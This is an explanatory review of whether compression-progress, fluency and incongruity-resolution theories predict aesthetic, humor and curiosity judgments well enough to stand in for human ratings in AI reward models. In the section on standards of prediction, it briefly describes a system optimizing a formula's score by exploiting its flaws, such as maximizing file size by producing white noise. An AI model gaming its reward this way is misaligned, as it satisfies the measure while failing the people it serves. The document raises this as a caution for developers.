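# Do compression-progress accounts predict aesthetic and humor judgments well enough to model human values?

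## What do compression-progress accounts say about beauty, interest and humor?

Compression-progress theory is an attempt to explain with a single formula why people find things beautiful, interesting or funny. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has developed it since 1990 and applied it to art, music and jokes in *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008). Its core idea is that people enjoy the moment when their experience becomes easier to predict or summarize, as when a listener catches the pattern in a melody. Psychologists have two related theories. Processing fluency theory ties beauty to how easily a person perceives or understands something. Incongruity-resolution theory traces humor to a clash with expectation that a person resolves by reinterpreting it.

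AI developers train their systems to produce what people like, mostly by collecting human ratings. If a compression-progress account gave a correct formula for what people like, developers could use it to replace some of those ratings or to check them.

### Beauty and interest in bits

The theory takes its unit, the bit, from data compression. An observer who can predict data can store it in less space, because only the surprises need to be recorded. An event to which the observer gave a probability of 1/2 takes one bit to record, and an event with a probability of 1/1,024 takes ten. This number of bits is the event's surprisal, the negative logarithm of its predicted probability. The total for a whole picture or song is its description length, which depends on what the observer already knows, so two people can have very different description lengths for the same song.

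Schmidhuber identifies beauty with a short description length. Among things an observer regards as comparable, the most beautiful is the one the observer can currently encode in the fewest bits. His main example is faces. Someone who has seen many faces can store a prototype and encode each new face as a list of deviations from it, so a face near the prototype takes few bits to encode and looks beautiful. Symmetry and simple proportions also save bits. He derives from this a preference for faces like one's own, because seeing one's own face in the mirror shifts the prototype towards it.

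The 2008 text has a sign error. It makes beauty proportional to the number of bits, so the picture with the longest description would be the most beautiful, but the rest of the paper assumes the opposite. On a later web page, *Formal Theory of Creativity & Fun & Intrinsic Motivation (1990-2010)*, Schmidhuber defines beauty as the negative number of bits, or B = −L, where L is description length.

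Interestingness is the rate at which beauty changes, I ~ dB/dt. In discrete steps, I(t) = B(t) − B(t−1) = L(t−1) − L(t). This is compression progress, the fall in description length when the observer finds a better way to encode the data. Suppose a viewer needs 1,000 bits to encode a picture before seeing its pattern and 400 bits after. The picture's beauty rises from −1,000 to −400, and the viewer makes 600 bits of progress. On the next viewing the picture still takes 400 bits, so its beauty is unchanged and the progress is zero. A screen of white noise of the same size takes 1,000 bits on every viewing because it has no pattern to find, and a blank wall might take ten bits each time. On this theory, both are boring because neither yields any progress.

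If the formula ranked everything in the gallery together, the blank wall would be the most beautiful object there, because it has the shortest description. The restriction to "comparable" things prevents this, but Schmidhuber leaves it to the observer to decide which things are comparable. Anyone who wanted to rank a portrait against a landscape would first have to decide whether the two are comparable.

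To measure compression progress, the observer must apply the old and the new encoding to the same data, or else a switch to easier data would count as learning. The total must also include the bits needed to describe the pattern itself. In the journal article *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)* (2010), Schmidhuber adds the bits that specify the predictor to the bits that record where its predictions fail. The 400 bits above might consist of 150 for the rule and 250 for the details that the rule misses. A viewer who memorized the picture dot by dot would make no progress, because the memorized copy would itself take 1,000 bits. One version of the measure also counts computing time, and treats halving that time as equal to saving one bit.

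Schmidhuber's first curious programs, in 1990, earned their reward from prediction error, which is simpler to measure than a change in it. Noise produces prediction errors forever, so such a program can get stuck watching it. In 1991 he switched the reward to improvements in prediction, which are impossible on noise.

In Schmidhuber's theory, beauty and interestingness are different properties, so a familiar face can be beautiful and boring at once. He equates only interestingness with fun, reward and "aesthetic value". Asking people how beautiful a picture is therefore tests a different part of the theory from asking how interesting it is. In psychology, *Aesthetic Pleasure versus Aesthetic Interest* (Graf and Landwehr, 2017) similarly treats pleasure and interest as two distinct positive responses to art. According to Consoli's (2017) commentary on that paper, pleasure in their model comes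 from effortless processing, while interest comes from working one's way out of a difficulty.

### Songs, drawings and jokes

Schmidhuber argues that the best song for a listener to play next has some unexpected harmonies or beats but is familiar enough for the listener to pick up the new regularity quickly. The listener has nothing more to learn from a song just heard ten times in a row, and won't find a pattern soon enough in a piece with completely unfamiliar rhythm and tonality. He likewise attributes the small audience for Arnold Schoenberg's twelve-tone music to the difficulty most people have hearing its structure, and says that those who have studied its principles tend to like it more. These explanations are plausible, but he computes no description length for any song or listener, and without one it is easy to say afterwards that a popular song must have been learnable.

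Schmidhuber made his own examples for visual art. In *Femme Fractale*, every line is a segment of a circle, and the circles follow a simple rule. The frame is a circle whose leftmost point is the center of another circle of the same size. Each point where two equal circles touch or cross is the center of two more, one of the same size and one half as large. A very short program can therefore encode the whole drawing. Viewers notice that the curves fit together long before they can say how, and Schmidhuber attributes their pleasure to finding out. He reports that people who understand the algorithm behind a similar drawing, of a butterfly and a vase, tend to appreciate it more than people who don't. Understanding the algorithm certainly lets them describe the drawing more briefly, but they may also admire the cleverness of the construction, and his report can't separate the two effects.

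Schmidhuber's joke is about the "Four Big F's" that drive living things: feeding, fighting, fleeing and mating. In his account, the reader expects another word with F, so the last word takes extra bits to encode. Almost at once the reader sees how it relates to the earlier text and to the missing F-word everyone knows, and the whole line then takes fewer bits. With invented numbers, if the reader gave "mating" a probability of about 1/1,000, it took ten bits at first. If it takes three once the reader has made the connection, the seven bits saved are the fun. If the list had ended in "Tuesday", the reader would have found no such connection and saved no bits.

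Schmidhuber's formula gives a single number, which does not distinguish amusement from admiration or pride. He applies the same formula to scientific discovery, and Newton's law of gravity saved bits on every falling object anyone had observed. If fun is the number of bits saved, the law should be far funnier than a joke. Schmidhuber does not separate these cases, and he likens laughter at a joke to his own grin while learning to juggle, as he kept three balls in the air for one second, then two, then four.

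### What Schmidhuber leaves out, and how he would test the rest

Schmidhuber excludes some pleasures that people call beautiful from his theory. A hot bath on a cold day feels good because it brings the body to the right temperature, and a song may be dear to someone because it recalls a first kiss. He counts both as external rewards. His artificial agents combine external reward and compression progress into one total, for instance by adding them, but he does not specify their relative weights for people. The exclusion is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to refute. If someone loves a song in which they have found nothing new for twenty years, a defender can always attribute this to a memory. A fair test needs material that has no such associations for the people judging it.

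He also rejects the idea of an ideal ratio between the expected and the unexpected in a work, which earlier writers on aesthetics had looked for, among them the mathematician George Birkhoff in 1933 and later the philosopher Max Bense. Such a ratio would be a property of the work alone, but compression progress depends on what the viewer has already learned, so the same painting can score differently for different viewers, or for the same viewer on different days.

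The paper ends by proposing an experiment in which people would try to predict sequences of events that follow rules they don't know at first, some more complex than others, and rate their enjoyment as they go. Schmidhuber asks whether enjoyment is strongest when predictions improve fastest, and whether it vanishes once predictions are perfect or have stopped improving. A "no" to either question would count heavily against the theory. In 2008 he had little evidence about people's enjoyment. He called his everyday examples anecdotal, and the study of human behavior he cites, by Pierre Baldi and Laurent Itti, concerned where people look rather than what they enjoy.

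### Level, change and sudden change

Fluency theory concerns how easily people process something. Reber, Schwarz and Winkielman (2004), in *Processing Fluency and Aesthetic Pleasure*, proposed that the easier the processing, the more positively people respond. They argue that ease feels good because it goes with successful recognition and with familiar things that are unlikely to do harm, and that people attribute this feeling to the object. Symmetry, strong contrast, repetition and typical examples of a category all make processing easier. Fluency is close to Schmidhuber's beauty, B, and predicts a preference for the same prototypical faces. López and Triesch (2026), in *Beauty is in the ELBO of the Beholder*, turn fluency into a coding score. They count a face as fluent if a neural network can reconstruct it accurately from a short internal code. Their score adds the remaining error to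 the length of the code, much as Schmidhuber adds the deviations to the length of the rule.

According to incongruity-resolution theory, a joke leads the listener to expect one thing and delivers another, and then a second reading suddenly makes sense of what seemed wrong. That second reading is the discovery of a new pattern, so the theory escapes Schmidhuber's complaint that most earlier explanations of humor stress surprise and leave out such discovery. The theory also requires the listener to be wrong first, whereas compression progress can occur without a mistaken expectation, as when someone gets better at juggling.

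Compression progress lies between the two and covers both slow and sudden change. Some of its other proponents put more weight on sudden change. In *Order and change in art*, Van de Cruys, Frascaroli and Friston (2024) argue that intense pleasure arises when people resolve uncertainty faster than they expected. Their main example is the "aha" after an impasse, as when a viewer struggles with black and white blotches and suddenly sees the object in them. Under this version, steady progress at the expected pace should bring little more than a sense of flow.

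Suppose three pictures each take a viewer 400 bits to encode today. The first has always taken 400. The second took 1,000 at first, then 60 fewer each day for ten days as the viewer got used to the painter's style. The third dropped from 1,000 to 400 within a second, when the viewer realized that what looked like a landscape was a sleeping man. If liking depends only on how easy a picture is to encode now, the viewer should like all three equally. Compression progress predicts no interest in the first picture, 60 bits of interest a day in the second and 600 bits at once in the third, so the total is the same for the second and third. Under incongruity resolution, only the third could be amusing. The table applies the same reasoning to everyday cases.

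| Object | Fluency (level) | Compression progress (change) | Incongruity resolution (sudden change after a clash) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetrical pattern, hundredth viewing | Liked | Beautiful, no longer interesting | Not funny |
| Unfamiliar musical style, learned over weeks | Disliked at first, then liked more and more | Interesting for as long as learning goes on | Not funny |
| Good joke, first hearing | Punch line is hard to process for a moment | Brief reward | Funny |
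| Same joke, tenth hearing | Easier than ever, so liked more | No reward | No clash left, so not funny |
| White noise | Disliked | Boring | A clash at most, with nothing to resolve it |

Some of these differences are not real conflicts, because the theories are about different responses, and a pattern can be pleasant, dull and unfunny at once. The theories disagree most sharply about things people already know well. Reber and colleagues wrote in 2004 that people go on enjoying symmetrical patterns and prototypical faces even after they have learned how easy these are to process. If pleasure is compression progress, that enjoyment should fade. *Fluency, prediction and motivation* (Yoo, Jasko and Winkielman, 2024), co-written by one of the original theorists, notes that nobody had tested the 2004 claim. It also distinguishes absolute fluency from relative fluency, which is processing that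 goes better than expected. Relative fluency already looks much like a theory of change.

Van de Cruys and colleagues point out that people may call something beautiful because they remember the pleasure it once gave them, even if they feel none now. A high rating on the hundredth viewing of a familiar pattern would then be compatible with zero compression progress. To tell the theories apart, an experimenter would have to measure people's pleasure during the viewing as well as their judgment afterwards.

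### Reward models and the appeal of a formula

A reward model is trained on human ratings or comparisons, and developers use its scores to train or steer another AI system. Typically, people see two outputs, such as two images made from the same request, and choose the better one. The reward model learns to give each output a score r that fits these choices. Under a common formula, the probability that people prefer A to B is 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))), so people choose A 50% of the time when the scores are equal and about 88% of the time when A scores 2 points higher. Developers then adjust the image generator to produce higher-scoring outputs.

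Such a model learns taste only from examples. The ratings cost money and cover only what the raters saw, and nobody can determine the rule it learns by inspecting the network. A formula like Schmidhuber's would need no ratings once confirmed. People could inspect and dispute it, and it could apply to kinds of music or pictures that no rater has heard or seen.

Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, want a formula that helps AI systems that make their own training material choose what is worth learning from. A system knows its progress only after it has spent the computing time, so they redefine interestingness as the compression progress that the system can still expect. They find that recent progress is the best sign of further progress. Under two of the three assumptions they examine about which data are likely, the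 chance of another breakthrough shrinks exponentially with the length of the stagnation since the last one.

They also consider a shortcut: asking a language model what people would find interesting, since it has learned from so much human writing. They grant that this works in practice, but object that what teaches a person something might not teach a machine anything, because the two know different things and learn in different ways. The same objection applies in reverse to using the formula as a model of human taste. A system that calculates compression progress with its own compressor measures only what is new to that system. To predict what will interest a particular person, it would need that person's description length before and after learning, so it would have to estimate what they already know and how quickly they learn.

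## How can these accounts be tested on people, and what counts as predicting well?

To test compression progress on people, researchers have to estimate indirectly how many bits a person needs to encode a picture. Nobody knows how to read that number from a brain, and researchers can't calculate it from the picture alone because it depends on the observer.

Schmidhuber gives the decimal expansion of pi as an example. The digits look random, and someone who tries to guess the next digit from the last few will do no better than chance, however long they practice. But someone who looks for a formula may find a short program that produces every digit. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives a harder case from cryptography. A short program can turn a secret key into a long sequence that no observer with realistic computing power can tell from noise without the key,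 though an observer who has the key can encode the sequence in very few bits.

A new object can also teach an observer something about older ones, so Herrmann and Schmidhuber measure the description length of the object together with everything the observer has already stored. A viewer who learns the rules of perspective from one painting may then encode a hundred remembered paintings more briefly. A researcher who looks only at that painting will miss most of the saving.

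### Five stand-ins

The easiest substitute for description length is the size of an image or sound file after a standard program such as ZIP has compressed it. ZIP has no model of faces or songs, so the file size reflects repetition in the data and misses most of what makes a face easy for a person to encode. File size also measures how compressible something is at one moment, not how much that improves with learning, so at best it measures Schmidhuber's beauty and not interest. Finzi and colleagues give the example of an animal photograph whose pixels have been shuffled. The result has high entropy, and its compressed file would be large, but there is nothing left in it to learn.

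A model trained on many songs or texts comes closer to an experienced listener or reader. For each note, it gives the entropy of its prediction and the surprisal of the note that follows. If it assigns four notes a probability of 1/4 each, the entropy is 2 bits, and so is the surprisal of whichever note follows. If it assigns one note 97% and three others 1% each, the entropy is 0.24 bits, but one of the unlikely notes would have a surprisal of 6.6 bits. Together, the two numbers can distinguish a surprise in an uncertain passage from one that comes when the listener felt sure. Neither measures learning, and white noise scores high on both. To measure learning, a researcher can train the model on the material and track how its errors fall. Finzi and colleagues use this approach to roughly estimate learnable structure from the area between the model's error curve and the level at which it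 settles. This measures the model's progress, which may differ from the listener's.

Bayesian surprise measures how much an observation changes someone's beliefs, calculated as the divergence between their probabilities before and after. Suppose a listener thinks a piece is equally likely to be in a major or a minor key, and after one chord is 90% sure it is major. The Bayesian surprise is 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5), or about 0.53 bits. Noise scores zero once the listener has recognized it as noise, a clear advantage over surprisal. But the researcher has to list the possible beliefs in advance, so the measure misses any new kind of pattern the listener discovers that isn't on the list. It also counts changes of belief that save no bits. If the listener had started 90% sure of a major key and a strange chord had left them at even odds, the surprise would have been larger, about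 0.74 bits, even though they had become less certain of the key.

Researchers can at least measure learning progress from a person's own guesses. The person repeatedly guesses the next item in a sequence, and the researchers calculate how fast accuracy rises. This slope doesn't measure the length of the rule the person has in mind, so someone who memorizes the sequence can improve as fast as someone who finds its pattern. Once every guess is right, accuracy can't rise any further, even if the person then notices a simpler rule. Slopes are also noisy. If someone makes 20 guesses in each block and is right about 70% of the time, luck alone typically moves the difference between two blocks by about 14 percentage points, enough to hide a real gain of 10 points.

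Researchers can also ask people whether they had an insight. Schmidhuber thinks that viewers of art may feel compression progress without being able to say which of their memories became easier to encode, so their reports might reveal progress that no guessing task would. But people may report an insight because they are pleased, and then a correlation between reported insight and liking would show only that two measures of pleasure are correlated.

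A test also needs a measure of enjoyment, preferably taken while the learning happens. Isik and Vessel (2019), in *Continuous ratings of movie watching reveal idiosyncratic dynamics of aesthetic enjoyment*, checked whether taking such a measure spoils the experience. They showed 50 people 30-second clips of landscapes and dance. In the first session, half turned a dial throughout each clip to rate their enjoyment, and the others only watched. The two groups' overall ratings did not differ significantly, though with 25 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest effect.

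### Better predictors can be worse models of people

Studies of reading suggest that the model that predicts best is not the best stand-in for a human observer. People tend to spend longer on words they did not expect, so a good model of a reader should assign high surprisal to the words that slow people down.

*Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit* (Oh and Schuler, 2022) compared 17 language models from three families, the largest with about 66 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The reading times came from 181 people who read stories and 10 who read newspaper editorials. Oh and Schuler first predicted these times from simple facts such as each word's length and position in the sentence, then added a model's surprisal and measured how much the prediction improved. In every family, on both sets of texts, the smallest model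 improved the prediction most and each larger one improved it less, although the larger models were better at predicting the text. The larger models' surprisal was too low for nouns, adjectives and especially names. A model that has seen a rare name in thousands of documents may expect it where a human reader slows down.

In a follow-up, *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best* (2023), Oh and Schuler found that the fit to reading times peaks after about two billion training tokens (words or pieces of words) and then declines. Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, explain the decline differently. They found that reading times correlate best with very simple statistics, such as how common a word is and how often it follows the word before it. Language models fit reading times best at about the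 stage of training when their predictions most resemble these statistics. Readers usually leave a word within a quarter of a second, which Michaelov and Levy think is too soon to have worked out the full meaning of everything before it.

The pattern does not hold everywhere. In *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained five Chinese models of different sizes on the same text and compared them with three sets of eye-tracking data. For a detective novel, the largest model improved the prediction of total reading time about twice as much as the smallest. For encyclopedia-style passages, the largest model improved the prediction less than a third as much as the smallest, and for news reports a medium-sized model did best.

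This matters for any attempt to calculate what a person would find surprising or instructive. A very strong model has been trained on far more text than any human has read, so it could predict a plot twist that astonishes a human reader, or make no progress on a text that teaches the reader a great deal. But small models aren't necessarily best for predicting taste. Reading time doesn't measure enjoyment, and if Michaelov and Levy are right, it largely reflects split-second guesses from the last word or two, whereas someone listening to a symphony has longer to think. Researchers have to check each model against people's judgments in the domain they want to predict, because its prediction score alone won't show how well it matches them.

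### From correlations to pairs

Most studies of taste report a correlation, r, between a predictor and people's ratings. Its square is the share of the variance in ratings that the predictor explains. Both numbers are hard to picture, so a more intuitive measure is how often the predictor would put two randomly chosen items in the right order.

| Correlation (r) | Explained variance (r²) | Random pairs in the right order |
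|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 1% | 53% |
| 0.3 | 9% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 67% |
| 0.65 | 42% | 73% |
| 0.8 | 64% | 80% |
| 0.9 | 81% | 86% |

The last column is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, which is exact if predictions and ratings jointly follow a normal distribution. Geometrically, if the predictor and the rating are two arrows separated by an angle whose cosine is r, the share of pairs in the wrong order is that angle divided by 180 degrees. The angle is 90 degrees when r is 0, so half the pairs are wrong, and 60 degrees when r is 0.5, so a third are wrong.

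A correlation of 0.3 between a theory's predictions and people's ratings can be strong evidence that the theory has found something real. But a predictor with that correlation picks the item people prefer in about 60 of 100 random pairs, compared with 50 by guessing. Converting correlations to pairwise accuracy also lets us compare psychological studies with reward models, which typically learn from pairs. The same predictor would do worse on two outputs of similar quality, because random pairs include many that are easy to predict.

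### How consistent people are, and how far they agree

No predictor can be expected to match a person's ratings perfectly, because people don't always rate the same thing the same way. Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, asked 95 women to rate 100 abstract paintings and 100 male faces twice, a week apart. On average, a woman's two sets of ratings correlated at 0.71 for the paintings and 0.80 for the faces. These correlations would overstate how consistent people's judgments are if people remembered their earlier ratings. Pombo, Brielmann and Pelli (2023), in *The intrinsic variance of beauty judgment*, tested for this by giving each image a name and later asking people to rate it from the name alone. They concluded that memory changes the measured variance of repeated ratings by only about 10% when people rate nine or more images.

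These correlations set the noise ceiling. If a person's repeated ratings correlate at 0.71, then 71% of the variance is stable and the rest is noise. A perfect predictor of the stable part would correlate with one set of ratings at √0.71, or 0.84, and would match that set's order on about 82% of random pairs. The person's own ratings from a week earlier would match about 75%.

A predictor that gives everyone the same answer has a lower ceiling, because people disagree with one another much more than with themselves. In Leder and colleagues' study, two people's ratings correlated at about 0.2 for paintings and about 0.5 for faces. The study used repeated ratings to separate personal taste from noise. For paintings, the variance was 0.46 for general appeal and 1.34 for particular people's responses to particular paintings, so personal taste made up 74% of their combined variance. For faces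 it made up 36%. If a tendency to give everything high ratings also counts as personal taste, the figures rise to 79% and 44%.

*Self-Relevance Predicts the Aesthetic Appeal of Real and Synthetic Artworks* (Vessel, Pasqualette and colleagues, 2023) attributes 10 to 20% of the reliable variance in ratings of artworks to shared taste. Reliable variance is the part that repeats when the same person rates again. People agree much more about faces and natural landscapes. *Genetic effects on variability in visual aesthetic evaluations are partially shared* (Bignardi, Smit and colleagues, 2024) found that stable individual differences made up 69% of all variance in 1,547 Australian twins' ratings of abstract images, compared with 44% for faces and 35% for scenes. *Stronger shared taste for natural aesthetic domains* (Vessel, Maurer and colleagues, 2018) found that people were about equally consistent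 with themselves in every domain, so the disagreement about art is not just due to careless rating.

Average ratings can hide differences between individual raters. *Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure* reports that when researchers randomly split the raters of a large set of photographs into halves, the two halves' average ratings correlated at 0.976, while two individual raters correlated at only about 0.40. If every pair of raters correlated at 0.40, a formula that predicted the average perfectly would correlate with one person's ratings at √0.40, or 0.63. It would correctly predict which of two photographs that person rated higher about 72% of the time. A study that reports a correlation of 0.9 with average ratings may therefore be excellent research but of limited use for predicting any one person's ratings.

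An average rating can hide how much people disagree. Pombo, Igdalova and Pelli (2024), in *Consensus and contention in beauty judgment*, found that photographs of a bull terrier and a farm had nearly the same average beauty, 3.5 and 3.7 on a seven-point scale. Most people rated the farm near the middle, but ratings of the dog clustered towards both ends. Averaging can also hide what influences people's ratings. Corradi, Chuquichambi and colleagues (2020), in *A new conception of visual aesthetic sensitivity*, found that people differ greatly in how much complexity, symmetry, curved contours and balance affect their liking. If half the viewers prefer complex designs and the other half prefer simple ones just as strongly, complexity won't correlate with the average rating, even though it affects everyone's ratings.

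Compression progress might predict judgments better than the shared-taste ceiling allows, because it is supposed to differ from person to person. Researchers can only benefit from this if they measure something about each person, such as what they already know or how fast they learn. File size and the surprisal from a single model give a work the same score for every viewer, so they can only explain shared taste. Personal taste may also have other sources. Vessel, Pasqualette and colleagues used a neural network to turn photographs related to each participant's memories, identity and interests into pictures in the style of existing artworks. Participants liked these more than matched pictures made for someone else. Schmidhuber would probably count much of that appeal as external reward rather than compression progress.

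### Three levels of "well enough"

The weakest standard is that a formula fits ratings researchers have already collected. A formula with enough adjustable parameters will always seem to meet it. Fitting 20 random features to the average ratings of 50 pictures, for example, "explains" about 41% of the variance on average. Even an honest fit may depend on which compressor or measure of surprise the researcher chose after seeing the data.

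A stricter standard is to predict ratings of new items by new people. The items must be new because other people's ratings of a song can predict a new listener's rating of it without any theory of music. *Visual features explain dynamic aesthetic experiences across distinct movie content* predicted moment-to-moment beauty ratings from properties of the image. Its models worked for viewers whose ratings they had not used and carried over from one film to another, though predictions for new viewers were less accurate for the artistic film *Loving Vincent* than for *Home*. A formula that meets this standard could help developers check human ratings or choose which outputs to show people.

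To replace human ratings in training, a formula would also have to stay accurate when a system optimizes for its score. Such a system tends to find the formula's mistakes, because it searches for whatever scores highest, including things unlike anything people have rated. In a collection of holiday photographs, for example, the more beautiful ones might tend to have larger files, because the dullest show blank walls and empty skies. But a system that maximized file size would produce white noise. Accurate predictions for the photographs would not have revealed this problem, so developers would have to ask people to rate what the system made.

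## Do people seek out and enjoy learning progress?

Choosing an activity, finding it interesting and enjoying it are three different things. A student may practice irregular verbs for a test, follow news of a train crash with great interest but no pleasure, and enjoy a film for the sixth time. Schmidhuber's artificial agents seek out compression progress, which he equates with both interestingness and fun. His theory therefore covers all three, but most experiments have measured only what people choose.

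### Four families of monsters

In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021) tested whether people choose activities at which their performance is changing. They recruited 400 people online and analyzed data from 382, excluding those who seemed inattentive. On each turn, a participant picked one of four families of cartoon monsters, saw a member of that family, guessed which of two foods it liked, then learned the answer. In the easiest family, a single feature, such as the size of a flame, decided the food. Monsters in the second family differed in two features, but only one mattered. In the third, the food depended on the combination of both features. In the fourth, the food was random, so there was nothing to learn.

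After 15 compulsory guesses per family, each participant made 250 more in whichever families they liked, for a flat payment of one dollar. Ten and colleagues told 196 participants to learn as much as they could about all four families, because there would be a test. The other 186 could do as they pleased.

The researchers then modeled how attractive each family was to each person at each moment:

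U = w₁ × PC + w₂ × LP

PC is the share of correct answers in the person's last 15 guesses in that family. LP, the learning progress, is the absolute difference between the share correct in the first ten of those guesses and the share correct in the last nine. Someone who gets two of the first six right, three of the next four and all of the last five has a PC of 10/15, or 0.67, and an LP of |5/10 − 8/9|, or 0.39. The higher a family's U, the more likely the person is to choose it next. The researchers estimated the weights w₁ and w₂ separately for each person from that person's choices.

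The model with both terms fitted best for 71% of the people told to learn and 74% of the others, even after a penalty for its extra term. This is good evidence that changes in performance matter to people's choices in some way. But the fit was loose. The model's average score corresponds to a probability of about 38% for the family a person chose, compared with 25% for guessing.

A better fit also doesn't show that people were drawn to learning progress, because a negative weight can improve the fit as much as a positive one. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average weight on learning progress was 0.06 for the people told to learn and 0.08 for the others, with a standard deviation of about 0.64 in each group. With averages this close to zero and such a wide spread, many people must have had negative weights, which means they tended to avoid families in which their performance was changing.

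The people told to learn spent 37% of their turns on the random family, more than on any other, and only about 23% on the hardest family they could have learned. Those not told to learn spent the most time, 33%, on the easiest family. Schmidhuber's agents, by contrast, are supposed to lose interest in both noise and things they have mastered.

Some participants behaved more like those agents. Among people whose choices mainly followed learning progress, 64% mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35% of those who mainly went wherever they scored worst. But Ten and colleagues grouped people using weights estimated from the same session. Someone who works out the third family's rule will show progress there and may stay for a while, so the comparison can't establish that following progress caused the better learning.

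### When to leave and where to go

*Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration* (Poli, Meyer and colleagues, 2022) separated the decision to leave an activity from the choice of the next one. In an online game, 55 students guessed where one of three cartoon characters would reappear from behind a hedge. The first kept roughly to one area but appeared at scattered points within it, the second was precise but often moved to a new spot, and the third was in between. Players could switch characters whenever they liked and earned nothing for good guesses. Poli and colleagues measured progress as the fall in a player's estimated prediction error from one turn to the next.

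Players were less likely to leave a character while they were making progress. One standard deviation more progress reduced the odds of leaving by 12%, so a player with a 10% chance of leaving would have a chance of about 9%. When players left, they tended to pick the character with more expected progress, but novelty mattered more. If two characters were otherwise equally attractive, one standard deviation more expected progress raised a character's chance of being picked from 50% to about 56%, while one standard deviation more novelty raised it to about 70%. Novelty mattered less as the game went on.

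According to Poli and colleagues, an earlier study with 64 games, by Baranes, Oudeyer and Gottlieb in 2014, found no such effect. Participants' reports of how much they had improved at each game did not predict what they played next. They preferred new games and moved from easier to harder ones. Poli and colleagues suspect that people are poor at judging their own progress. If so, an AI developer could not predict people's choices from learning progress simply by asking them how much progress they had made.

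In *Exploration in 4-year-old children is guided by learning progress and novelty*, Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2024) gave a touchscreen version of the game to 102 children and analyzed the 87 who had played enough with every character. These children, too, favored characters that were newer or likely to bring more progress, and the two effects were about equally large. But the estimate for progress was very uncertain and compatible with almost no effect. As a group, the children did not get better at guessing during the game, so luck may explain much of what the model counted as progress. Children who did learn tended to stay with a character while they were improving, but the estimates suggest that those who learned poorly were less likely to stay when they were improving.

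Adults differ as well. In *Autistic traits foster effective curiosity-driven exploration* (Poli, Koolen and colleagues, 2024), 70 current or recent students played a longer version and filled in a questionnaire. Those who described themselves as more attached to sameness and routine picked characters on which they expected to make more progress, while the rest picked characters on which they expected to make smaller errors. A model that gave everyone the same weight on learning progress would describe neither group well.

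### Does getting worse count as progress?

These studies measure different quantities. Poli and colleagues keep the sign of learning progress, so a player whose errors grow has negative progress and should want to leave. Ten and colleagues use the absolute value, a choice that Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024) defend in *Why learning progress needs absolute values*. Suppose a player has climbed from 50% to 90% correct, and then the rule changes and the score falls back to 50%. Signed progress is now −0.4, so the player should give up just when there is a new rule to discover. Absolute progress is 0.4, as high as during the climb.

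People explore more after a task changes. Chartouny and colleagues cite an experiment by Collins and Koechlin in which exploratory responses rose from 5% to 40% within three or four turns of a change. They also cite an arithmetic study by Sayalı and colleagues in which absolute progress predicted people's behavior and pupil size better than signed progress did. Chartouny and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreed formula for learning progress and ask for experiments that compare the candidates on the same task.

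However, dropping the sign makes luck count as progress. In the random monster family, a player is right about half the time and never improves. Signed progress averages zero there because lucky and unlucky runs cancel out over time. Without the sign, luck alone produces an average LP of about 0.14 under Ten and colleagues' formula for as long as the player keeps guessing, while a family the player has mastered completely scores zero. The absolute version therefore rewards watching noise to some extent, which Schmidhuber wanted to avoid when he stopped rewarding his programs for prediction error.

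Both versions compare errors on different guesses, whereas Schmidhuber compares an old and a new way of encoding the same data, so neither is really compression progress. When a rule changes, the player has not yet saved any bits but has a new chance to save some. Absolute progress may therefore be a reasonable guide to where people will look next but a bad measure of their pleasure. Players probably don't enjoy dropping from 90% to 50% accuracy as much as they enjoyed the rise to 90%.

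### What makes something interesting

The psychologist Paul Silvia explains interest by two judgments, or appraisals, that a person makes about an event. *Interest and Confusion Contrasting Theoretical Approaches* describes the first as a judgment of whether the event is new, sudden or unfamiliar, and the second, called coping potential, as a judgment of whether the person can understand it. People find new things interesting when they feel able to understand them and confusing when they don't. For example, a chess problem might confuse a beginner but interest a club player.

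Silvia tested the account in four studies published in 2005, using materials such as random polygons. In one, people could look at each item for as long as they liked, and he took viewing time as a sign of interest. He concluded that "it seems unlikely that pleasantness is central to interest", as Improbable Research's *He's Interested in Interesting-ness* (2010) reported. A later study, *Aesthetic Emotions and Aesthetic People* (2015), accordingly measured interest, pleasure and confusion separately instead of asking how much people liked each artwork. Novelty had a stronger effect on the interest and pleasure of people with more open personalities.

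According to the review *Visualizing the Impact of Art*, Silvia also objects that fluency theories predict only a general good or bad feeling. His own account may be too simple as well. *Comparing competing characterizations suggests there might be more than one type of interest* (2024) found that his two appraisals predicted interest, but much less strongly once the researchers added other appraisals, and that a different set predicted it better. The researchers suggest that there are several kinds of interest, since a film can be interesting because it is beautiful or because it is informative.

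Silvia's two appraisals resemble an estimate of future compression progress, because they require that there is something left to learn and that the person expects to be able to learn it. The person makes this estimate before learning, and it may be wrong. The evidence for the appraisals therefore supports Herrmann and Schmidhuber's later version of the theory more than the original one. The later version defines interestingness as expected progress, while the original treats interest as the progress itself.

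Even expected progress may not describe how curious people feel. Schmidhuber writes that an agent will get bored with things that take more effort to learn than others do. In *More Time and Effort, Same Curiosity*, Liquin (2026) tested how time and effort affect curiosity in three experiments with 419 people. In the first, participants saw a trivia question, were told that getting the answer would take either 15 or 60 key presses, and rated their curiosity from 1 to 7. The average rating was 3.56 when the answer required 60 presses and 3.53 when it required 15.

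In the third experiment, people had to solve a word puzzle within nine seconds to see the answer. They solved 95% of the easy puzzles they tried and 42% of the hard ones, so they were much less likely to learn anything from a hard puzzle. Yet among those who had to try every puzzle, curiosity was about the same before hard puzzles (an average of 4.17) as before easy ones (4.18). Difficulty did affect which puzzles people chose to try. Those who were free to skip tried about nine of the ten easy puzzles and eight of the ten hard ones.

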